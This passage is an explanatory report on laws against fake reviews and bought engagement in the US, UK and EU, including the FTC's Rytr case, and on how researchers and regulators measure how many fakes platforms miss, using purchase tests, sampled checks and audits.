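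The ban on conditional payments covers recruited reviewers, whom detectors struggle to catch. A seller who refunds a customer in return for five stars breaks the rule even if the customer bought and liked the product and wrote the review herself. A customer who has an AI model phrase her opinion of a kettle is not liable, because the review describes her own experience.

"Fake indicators" include inauthentic followers, views, likes, shares and comments, according to BCLP's *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators* (2024). The FTC's ban on buying or selling them applies only if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that they were fake. A café owner who pays $10 for thousands of followers would struggle to argue that she didn't know, but she might have a defence if her marketing agency bought them without telling her. The fakes must also misrepresent someone's influence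 for a commercial purpose, so a politician who buys followers before an election probably doesn't break this rule.

To win civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the company knew, or that the circumstances imply it knew, that the rule prohibited what it did. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, so a hundred fake reviews could in theory cost a company up to $5.3 million. The government normally raises such penalties every year, but OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* cancelled that year's increase because a lapse in government funding had left OMB without the inflation figure for October 2025.

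By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). That case, against a company called Growth Cave, was mainly about false promises of income, though some of the people in its testimonials had allegedly not disclosed that they worked for it. In December, the FTC also sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name. The template letter gives the example of a business that pays its employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family.

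The clearest case so far concerns TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. In April 2026, the FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees had written several thousand of the five-star reviews on its website, and that the company had offered customers free products and discounts for posting more. The FTC also accused TruHeight of using bots with fake profiles to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. According to Truth in Advertising's account of the complaint, TruHeight had bought more than 150 such profiles. The FTC announced that the final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but that the company and its two owners have to pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest.

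In May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair businesses that didn't exist. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the owner, employees and relatives allegedly posted five-star reviews and bought more, using stolen pictures of real people. A suit that the FTC (2026) filed in October against an alleged government impersonation scheme also involves fake reviews.

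These cases target businesses that used fakes to sell something else. The FTC used its older powers against an engagement seller in 2019, when Devumi and its owner settled what Smith and Gordon (2019), in *Website and Its Operator Settle FTC Charges They Sold Fake Indicators*, call the first complaint of its kind. Many of today's sellers seem to operate from Russia or China, where an American lawsuit is unlikely to reach them, so it makes sense to pursue their American customers.

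The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide for itself whether a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In March 2026, the CMA announced in *Fake and misleading reviews* that it was investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to praise its crematoria and whether the food company Pasta Evangelists offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews.

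In the EU, a consumer protection directive has banned businesses from submitting or commissioning false reviews since May 2022. It also covers false "social endorsements", such as likes. National authorities enforce it, so a buyer's risk varies by country.

### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing service that used to include a tool called "Testimonial & Review". On 25 September 2024, before the reviews rule took effect, the FTC published a complaint accusing the company of breaking the law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

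In its complaint, the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool could write detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* recounts that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The FTC argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. It accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive, which can be illegal even for a company that deceives nobody itself. It also called the service unfair because the tool could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy.

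Rytr had not posted any reviews. It settled without admitting liability, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order that banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would also make the makers of pencils, printers and word processors liable, since people can use those products to write false advertisements.

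A year later, Ferguson was chairman and the majority that had approved the order was gone. The White House's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the commission set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent. FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception, and finds that the complaint fitted none of them:

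- **The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.** The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written any, or identify a single false review that a customer had made and used.
- **The product is inherently deceptive.** The complaint itself acknowledged a legitimate use, which was to give customers a first draft to edit.
- **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.** Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any that had appeared online.

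The unfairness charge required a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits didn't outweigh. The commission found that the complaint didn't show that any injury was likely and gave no evidence for dismissing the benefits.

Ferguson's comparison with pencils is too broad, because a pencil doesn't supply the facts in a review. If someone types "dog shampoo, five stars" and gets a paragraph about a spaniel that has stopped scratching, the software has made up those details. The order also left Rytr free to sell a general writing tool, because it covered only services dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose.

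The FTC's original complaint against Rytr had a serious gap. A made-up draft deceives shoppers only if someone posts it, and an honest customer could correct the details first. The FTC would have had a much stronger case if it had matched some of the generated text with reviews on Amazon or Google. Its best evidence was the volume of reviews generated. Ten thousand reviews in a month is more than 300 a day, which no customer could write from experience. A marketing agency might produce that many drafts for its clients, but it wouldn't have used the products either. That volume seems like reason enough for a company to question the subscriber.

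A company that sells a general writing tool shouldn't be responsible for every fake written with it. It is harder to defend a company that advertises a review generator, can see one subscriber producing thousands of reviews and keeps serving them. The 2025 decision still allows a case against such a company, since a supplier with reason to know can be liable. The decision came from an agency rather than a court, and that agency had reached the opposite conclusion on the same complaint before its membership changed. A later commission could reverse the decision.

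British law may be stricter, because it also bans offering businesses a service that facilitates fake reviews. A general chatbot probably isn't such a service, but a tool advertised to shops with the promise of "100 customer reviews in a minute" might be. The EU directive covers businesses that submit or commission false reviews, and a toolmaker normally does neither.

### Platforms

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents most lawsuits that would treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Amazon is therefore generally not liable for a fake review just because it appears on Amazon. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the FTC's rule also exempts companies from some of its provisions if they merely host reviews.

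This protection doesn't cover what a company itself does with the reviews. The FTC charged the review platform Sitejabber with inflating its clients' average ratings and review counts, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*. The FTC accused both Rytr and Sitejabber of giving others the means to deceive, but Sitejabber had allegedly produced the misleading numbers itself.

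The fashion retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle several allegations, including that it misled shoppers about the authenticity of its reviews (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The settlement prohibits Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability. The payment also covers claims about delivery times and the origin of its cotton, so it is unclear how much of it was for the reviews.

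UK law requires anyone who publishes reviews, including platforms, to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones off the site and remove those that get through. A platform doesn't break the law every time it misses a fake, but lacking an adequate system can itself be illegal.

Google and Amazon made commitments to the CMA before it used its new powers on reviews. In January 2025, Google promised better processes against fake reviews and penalties for businesses that benefit from them, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). These penalties include the public warnings on business pages. That June, Amazon promised to detect fakes faster, punish the sellers and reviewers responsible, and act against sellers who attach a popular product's reviews to a different product. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* notes that both commitments ended investigations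 under the older law.

The CMA's first review cases under the new Act include two about how platforms calculate their scores. It is investigating whether the car sales site Autotrader left out one-star reviews that the review company Feefo had moderated, and whether the delivery service Just Eat used a rating system that inflated some restaurants' stars. Either practice could mislead customers even if every review were genuine. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reported in October 2026 that all the review investigations were still open. The CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April, but none in these cases.

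The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't make platforms liable for illegal content they don't know about. But it requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services could harm elections, public debate and other interests, including through "inauthentic use or automated exploitation". They must also take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their global turnover.

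In December 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok over risks to elections, including coordinated manipulation during Romania's presidential vote. Opening a case means only that the Commission suspects a violation. In December 2025, it found X in violation and fined it €120 million, partly because X sold blue "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts, which made it harder for users to judge which ones were genuine. That part of the decision relied on the Act's ban on deceptive design and did not establish how much a platform must do to find fake accounts.

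### SIM farms

The UK has also tried to restrict the equipment. In April 2025, the government announced a ban on owning or supplying a SIM farm without a good reason, with unlimited fines in England and Wales. The ban was part of the Crime and Policing Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of 2025, so it could not have taken effect before 2026. Some accounts wrongly say it became law in April 2025.

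The Cambridge index's average price of ten cents for a British phone verification covers the year to July 2025, so it can't show whether the ban works. If British numbers become more expensive once police start seizing equipment, while prices in similar countries stay the same, that would suggest the ban is working. Even then, sellers could switch to foreign numbers for platforms such as Facebook.

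### Whether the laws have reduced fakes

There doesn't yet seem to be good evidence that any of these laws has reduced the number of fake reviews or likes. The most encouraging figures come from the CMA, which checked more than 100 review publishers in 2025. Over half lacked an adequate policy on fake reviews, according to Cripps' *Fake reviews you could be fined even if innocent*. The CMA wrote to 54 companies, and 90% of them made changes, but a site can improve its policy without catching more fakes.

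*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a Canadian report on fake Amazon and Google reviews, found that sellers of these reviews still operate "in plain sight", often through Facebook.

It's also hard to detect a decline in fake reviews when nobody knows how common they were before. The CMA cites an estimate that up to 50% of online reviews are fake, while the Transparency Company's figure for home, legal and medical services was 14%. A better approach would be to compare reviews of similar businesses in the UK and in a country where Google made no such promises, before and after January 2025.

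The CMA tells shoppers to be wary of reviews that feel "a bit too slick" and to trust their instincts. This advice may not help much, since instinct was little use to the readers Meng and colleagues tested.

Penalties can deter buyers only if they have a realistic chance of getting caught. For the restaurant with $1 million in revenue, an extra half star might bring in $25,000. If a tenth of that is profit, the restaurant gains $2,500, and the expected cost of a single maximum penalty would exceed that gain only if the chance of paying it were above about 5%. The FTC has publicly accused only a few companies of breaking its rule in two years, while the research assistants in the Amazon study found about 1,500 offending products in nine months.

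## Measuring how much gets through

Platforms and review sites usually report their success against fakes as a number of removals. But that number is the product of two others that outsiders can't see:

removals = number of fakes × recall

Suppose a site has a million fake accounts and finds half of them. The next year sellers open two million, and the site finds 40%. Removals rise from 500,000 to 800,000, even though the site has become worse at finding fakes. The number it misses rises from 500,000 to 1.2 million.

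### What the companies' figures show

Companies have explained similar increases in opposite ways. *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year* (Segarra, 2019) reports that Facebook's removals rose from 1.2 billion in the last quarter of 2018 to 2.2 billion in the next. The company blamed an increase in automated attacks. Trustpilot removed 3.3 million fake reviews in 2023, its chief executive wrote in Fortune (2024), and 4.5 million in 2024. Trustpilot credited its improved systems, according to TechInformed. In 2025 the total was 7.8 million, according to BriefGlance. Both companies may be right, but the totals would look the same if Facebook had improved its detection and Trustpilot had attracted more fake reviews.

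Removals also rise and fall with the number of honest users. Google blocked or removed 55 million reviews on Maps in 2020, 20 million fewer than in 2019. Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* attributes the drop to people going out less and writing fewer reviews. The count rose to 240 million in 2024 and 292 million in 2025, according to Google's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* and an earlier post. These figures cover all reviews that broke Google's rules, not only fake ones.

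A falling count is just as hard to interpret. TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026), but about 86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Khusoko (2026). Sellers may have opened fewer accounts, or TikTok may have missed more of them. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, because the Pakistan Press Foundation gives it as 143.8 million.

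Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023 and more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives only "hundreds of millions", so readers can't tell whether the number rose or fell.

Meta is more helpful, because it also estimates what share of Facebook's users are fake:

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts removed | Estimated share of users |
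|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

The figures for the second half of the year come from Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026). Removals fell by almost a third in the second quarter while the estimated share of fakes rose, and both rose in the fourth quarter. The switch from monthly to daily users makes the two halves of the year hard to compare. Meta also leaves blocked sign-ups out of its removal count, so stopping more fakes at registration could make the count fall.

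### The NATO purchase test

In a purchase test, researchers buy fake engagement themselves, so they know how many fakes there are. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence ran its sixth such test between September and November 2025, described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026). The team opened 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts, then ordered followers, likes, comments, shares and views from ten sellers.

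The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The researchers identified 30,011 accounts behind the fake engagement. They tracked the engagement for four weeks and, after five weeks, checked which accounts still existed.

| Platform | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement left, 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
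| X | 82% | 74% | 83% | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 97% | 92% | 90% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | | | | | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 92% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 100% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 68% or 83% |

TikTok has two figures for 2025 because the researchers' table gives 68% and their text gives 83%. The text groups TikTok with Instagram among the weaker platforms. That fits 83% better, since 68% would put TikTok ahead of both Facebook and VKontakte, a Russian social network.

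Most of the improvement since 2020 came between 2024 and 2025. Across the six platforms other than Bluesky, the average share of bought engagement still in place after four weeks was 95% in 2022 and 89% in 2024, then fell to between 67% and 69% in 2025.

Platforms also removed more of the accounts, averaging 50.4% in 2025. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) reported an average of about 15% for the previous round. Much of the increase came from VKontakte, which had removed only 2% of the accounts in 2024. Without VKontakte and Bluesky, the average still rose from 18% to 40%. The platforms also had five weeks to find the accounts in 2025, compared with four in the previous round.

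### Sign-ups, delivery and user reports

The researchers also tested how easily they could open accounts. Facebook blocked new accounts as they tried to open more, YouTube asked for further phone verification, and TikTok temporarily restricted registration by mobile phone. Bluesky did not impede registration by hand. When the researchers used software to register, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts at once, but automated registration worked on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. They could not automate registration on VKontakte, which requires a mobile app.

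Platforms with strict registration checks did not always catch fakes later. Facebook was among the hardest platforms to join, yet 79% of the fake engagement there was still up after four weeks. X let the software join but removed more than half of the fake engagement.

Sellers delivered more slowly in 2025, completing about 76.5% of the ordered engagement within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. Delivery was fastest on TikTok and Instagram and slowest on VKontakte. The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign of better defences, which is plausible because sellers must replace whatever a platform removes. But sellers might also slow down to avoid the bursts that lockstep detectors flag.

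Sellers can also make up for removals by delivering more than the customer ordered. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) found them doing this increasingly often. If a customer orders 100 likes, receives 130 and loses a fifth of them, she still has 104. A platform's removal rate can therefore rise without the customer ending up with less than she paid for.

A platform's average can also hide large differences between types of engagement. In 2024, X let through about 50% of the fake comments and 43% of the fake shares, but all the fake likes.

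Reporting fake accounts had little effect. Five weeks after the 2025 purchases, the researchers reported a sample of the accounts. Within five days, Facebook had removed the largest share, nearly a quarter, while X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already caught most of the fakes themselves, so the remaining accounts may have been the hardest to recognise.

The response had been even weaker in 2022, when the researchers reported 150 accounts on each platform and no platform removed more than 3% of them. Platforms told Fredheim and colleagues that they tend to wait for a certain number of reports before acting on an account. This protects people from malicious reports, but it also means reports from one careful investigator have very little effect.

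Some of the reported accounts eventually disappeared. When the researchers rechecked the 2022 accounts two years later, only 11% of those on X were still active, compared with 82% to 95% of those on YouTube and TikTok.

### Deleted accounts whose likes remain

VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts, but 70% of the engagement stayed up. If deleting an account had also deleted its likes and comments, and the accounts had been equally active, only about 4% would have remained. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts, but the engagement did not fall.

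A platform that reports only how many accounts it closed could look very successful while its like counts stayed almost as wrong as before. Anyone responsible for a score needs to recalculate it after each round of removals and measure its accuracy separately from the number of accounts closed.

### What happened when TikTok saw the posts

TikTok was the only platform that agreed to discuss the 2025 results. After the researchers gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake engagement from that sample, but fake engagement stayed up on the posts the researchers had not shared.

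This doesn't show that TikTok's software could have recognised the fakes on its own. Once TikTok knew a post belonged to the experiment, it could assume nearly all the engagement on it was fake. Finding the same accounts among millions of real users is much harder.

Researchers therefore need to finish measuring before they tell a platform which posts they used, and to keep some posts secret even then. If TikTok had received the list of all 126 posts before the check, it might have appeared to remove everything.

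### Price as a measure

When a platform removes fake accounts, sellers have to replace them and eventually pass on the cost. Fredheim and colleagues therefore consider rising prices a strong sign that defences are working. The useful figure is the cost of engagement that survives:

price per item ÷ share still up

If 100 likes cost €1 on both X and Bluesky, a like that lasts four weeks would cost 2.3 cents on X and 1 cent on Bluesky.

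As part of the 2025 test, the researchers bought fake accounts that were ready to run ads and spent €130 on campaigns, which brought 206,234 views and 200 likes. They expected the views and likes to come naturally, and many of them may have come from real people the platforms showed the ads to. For another €121, they received 17,442 fake comments on the ads, at about 0.7 cents each.

The results behind that average varied widely by platform. After three days, Instagram had more than three times as many fake comments as the researchers had ordered, while X had about 25% of the order and YouTube 21%. Facebook had less than 1%, and TikTok had none, even though TikTok removed the fewest accounts in the main test.

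A platform can also be cheap for one service and expensive for another. A fake account on X cost only 1.3 cents, compared with 71.5 cents on VKontakte, but X was the most expensive platform for a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. Perhaps accounts on X are easy to open but don't last long. Fake views on X had become so cheap that €10 bought 156,000. The Cambridge index of phone verification prices covers only the cost of opening an account.

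Demand and competition affect prices too. The price of the basket on Facebook kept falling in 2025, although Facebook removed more accounts and engagement than in 2024. A price rise is better evidence when removals rise at the same time, as they did on X.

Sellers' income could provide another measure. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced four of the researchers' ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers. One seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single address since September 2023. Payments to that address peaked in 2024 and dropped after that year's elections, so a fall in income may reflect fewer customers rather than better defences. Sellers can also use several addresses, so any such total is a minimum.

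### How far to trust the test

The 2025 report contains other inconsistencies. It gives €252 as the cost of the main purchases in one place and as the cost of the advertising experiment in another. The two advertising payments add up to €251, so the figure probably belongs to the advertising experiment, which leaves the cost of the main purchases unclear. The comment totals for the two experiments, 17,553 and 17,442, are close enough that they may overlap. The summary says that X removed about half of the fake accounts, but the detailed results say 82%.

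The general picture holds, but differences of a few percentage points between platforms mean little, because there were only about 18 posts per platform and the accounts came from ten sellers. If 4,000 accounts on one platform were independent, a removal rate of 50% would be accurate to within about 1.5 points. But a platform that finds one of a seller's accounts may find them all. If it caught every account from five of the ten sellers and none from the others, the true rate for the whole market could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. VKontakte's jump from 2% to 96% may partly reflect which sellers the researchers happened to use.

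The researchers could also identify only some of the accounts. In 2024, for example, they could see which accounts had posted fake comments on YouTube and TikTok but not which had provided the likes.

Platforms told Fredheim and colleagues that they concentrate on content likely to reach many people or cause harm, and the researchers deliberately made their posts harmless and obscure. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk thought the small scale of the 2024 test probably explained why most platforms missed it. Platforms might therefore catch a large political campaign more often. But its organisers could split the work into small orders from different sellers, or pay for better accounts than the cheap ones in the test.

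Ignoring small commercial orders also leaves the accounts that fill them available for other uses. The accounts from the 2025 test mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and ordinary products, but some promoted politicians, and hundreds followed Facebook pages presented as Chinese news sources.

A visible fake like may also do less damage than it seems to. Fredheim and colleagues report that platforms have put more effort into limiting the reach of manipulated posts than into keeping sellers out. If a platform shows a fake like but ignores it when ranking posts, the like still counts as a failure in a purchase test, even though it has affected only readers. Purchase tests also don't measure how many real users the platform wrongly removes.

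### Testing review sites

The same method works for reviews. Walsh's *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes how the British consumer group Which? invented a business called Gold Lion Labs and bought five-star reviews for it. The UK has since banned fake reviews, so the three sites may have improved.

Eleven reviews appeared on Facebook in one day, and 19 appeared on Google within a week. Reviews took longer to appear on Trustpilot, but after three weeks the business had 19 five-star reviews there and a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category. Two of the Trustpilot reviews were written in French and read: "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

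The purchases also led Which? to other customers of the same sellers. It found 168 businesses that had reviews from 19 Facebook profiles that had also reviewed Gold Lion Labs. Facebook removed 18 of the 29 profiles that Which? reported. It removed the other 11 only after further pressure, more than a month after the first report.

A test with one fake business can show that a seller of fake reviews could get past a site's checks and how those reviews affect the score customers see, but not what share of fake reviews the site catches. A larger test could use many invented businesses and record how far each score rises and how long it stays there. Researchers would have to keep real customers from relying on those scores, and buying the reviews would still fund the sellers.

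### Random samples checked by people

A purchase test estimates how much bought engagement a platform misses, but it can't show how common fakes are. To find that out, a platform can take a random sample of accounts or comments and have people check each one. If 500 of 10,000 sampled accounts are fake, the share across the platform is 5%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points.

The estimate depends on how accurately reviewers can tell fake accounts from real ones. If 5% of accounts are fake, and reviewers spot 60% of them but wrongly label 1% of real accounts as fake, they will report 3.95%. A larger sample would reduce the random error but not this bias. If better training then lets reviewers spot 80% of the fakes, the reported share will rise to 4.95%, even though the true share is still 5%.

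Meta has had this problem with other kinds of content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook to reviewers who had learned to label it more accurately. In early 2026, Meta gave a similar explanation for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram. A company that changes its training should have reviewers recheck part of an old sample, to separate the effect of the new training from any real change in the content.

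If the reviewers' error rates are known, there is a simple correction:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (3.95% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%) = 5%. The reviewers' recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the fakes they missed. Researchers could use purchase tests to estimate it, by adding accounts they know are fake to the sample without telling the reviewers and seeing what share they catch. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of fakes the researchers had bought.

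Meta plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are. This would make larger samples practical, but if the same kind of model both removes content and measures what remains, the measurement may miss the same fakes that the removal missed. People would still need to check some of the model's decisions.

Samples should also account for how many people see each item. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) weights posts by exposure to estimate misinformation on six platforms. The estimates range from about 2% on LinkedIn to about 20% on TikTok. Including abusive and borderline posts raises TikTok's figure to about 34%, so comparisons between platforms need a single definition of misinformation. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) repeats the method, which lets readers track changes over time.

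Weighting fake comments by exposure would distinguish one that a million people saw from one that almost nobody saw. But outsiders would need the platform's data on devices and registrations to judge whether a short comment was fake, while they can check a false claim about a vaccine by reading it.

### Outside audits

An auditor with access to that data could choose the sample, rather than leaving that to the company, and check the company's definitions and arithmetic. The auditor could also find out whether the platform had silently excluded a fake like from its ranking, which purchase tests can't reveal.

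Outside reviews depend heavily on what companies choose to report. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), for example, evaluates the actions that Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok reported for the first half of 2024. The code was voluntary then, but since July 2025 it has been part of the EU's Digital Services Act framework. Science Feedback says this creates a legal basis for enforcement for the first time.

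Better reports would help even without full access. Fredheim and colleagues want companies to publish how many fake accounts, likes, views, followers, shares and comments they prevent and remove, how quickly they act, and how large they think the problem is. TikTok published some of this in 2022, reporting that it had prevented or removed more than 26 billion fake engagements in one quarter. In that year's purchase test, 97% of the fake engagement on TikTok was still up after four weeks. An auditor could investigate why the two results differed so much, perhaps by checking whether most of the 26 billion came from crude attacks that TikTok blocked immediately.
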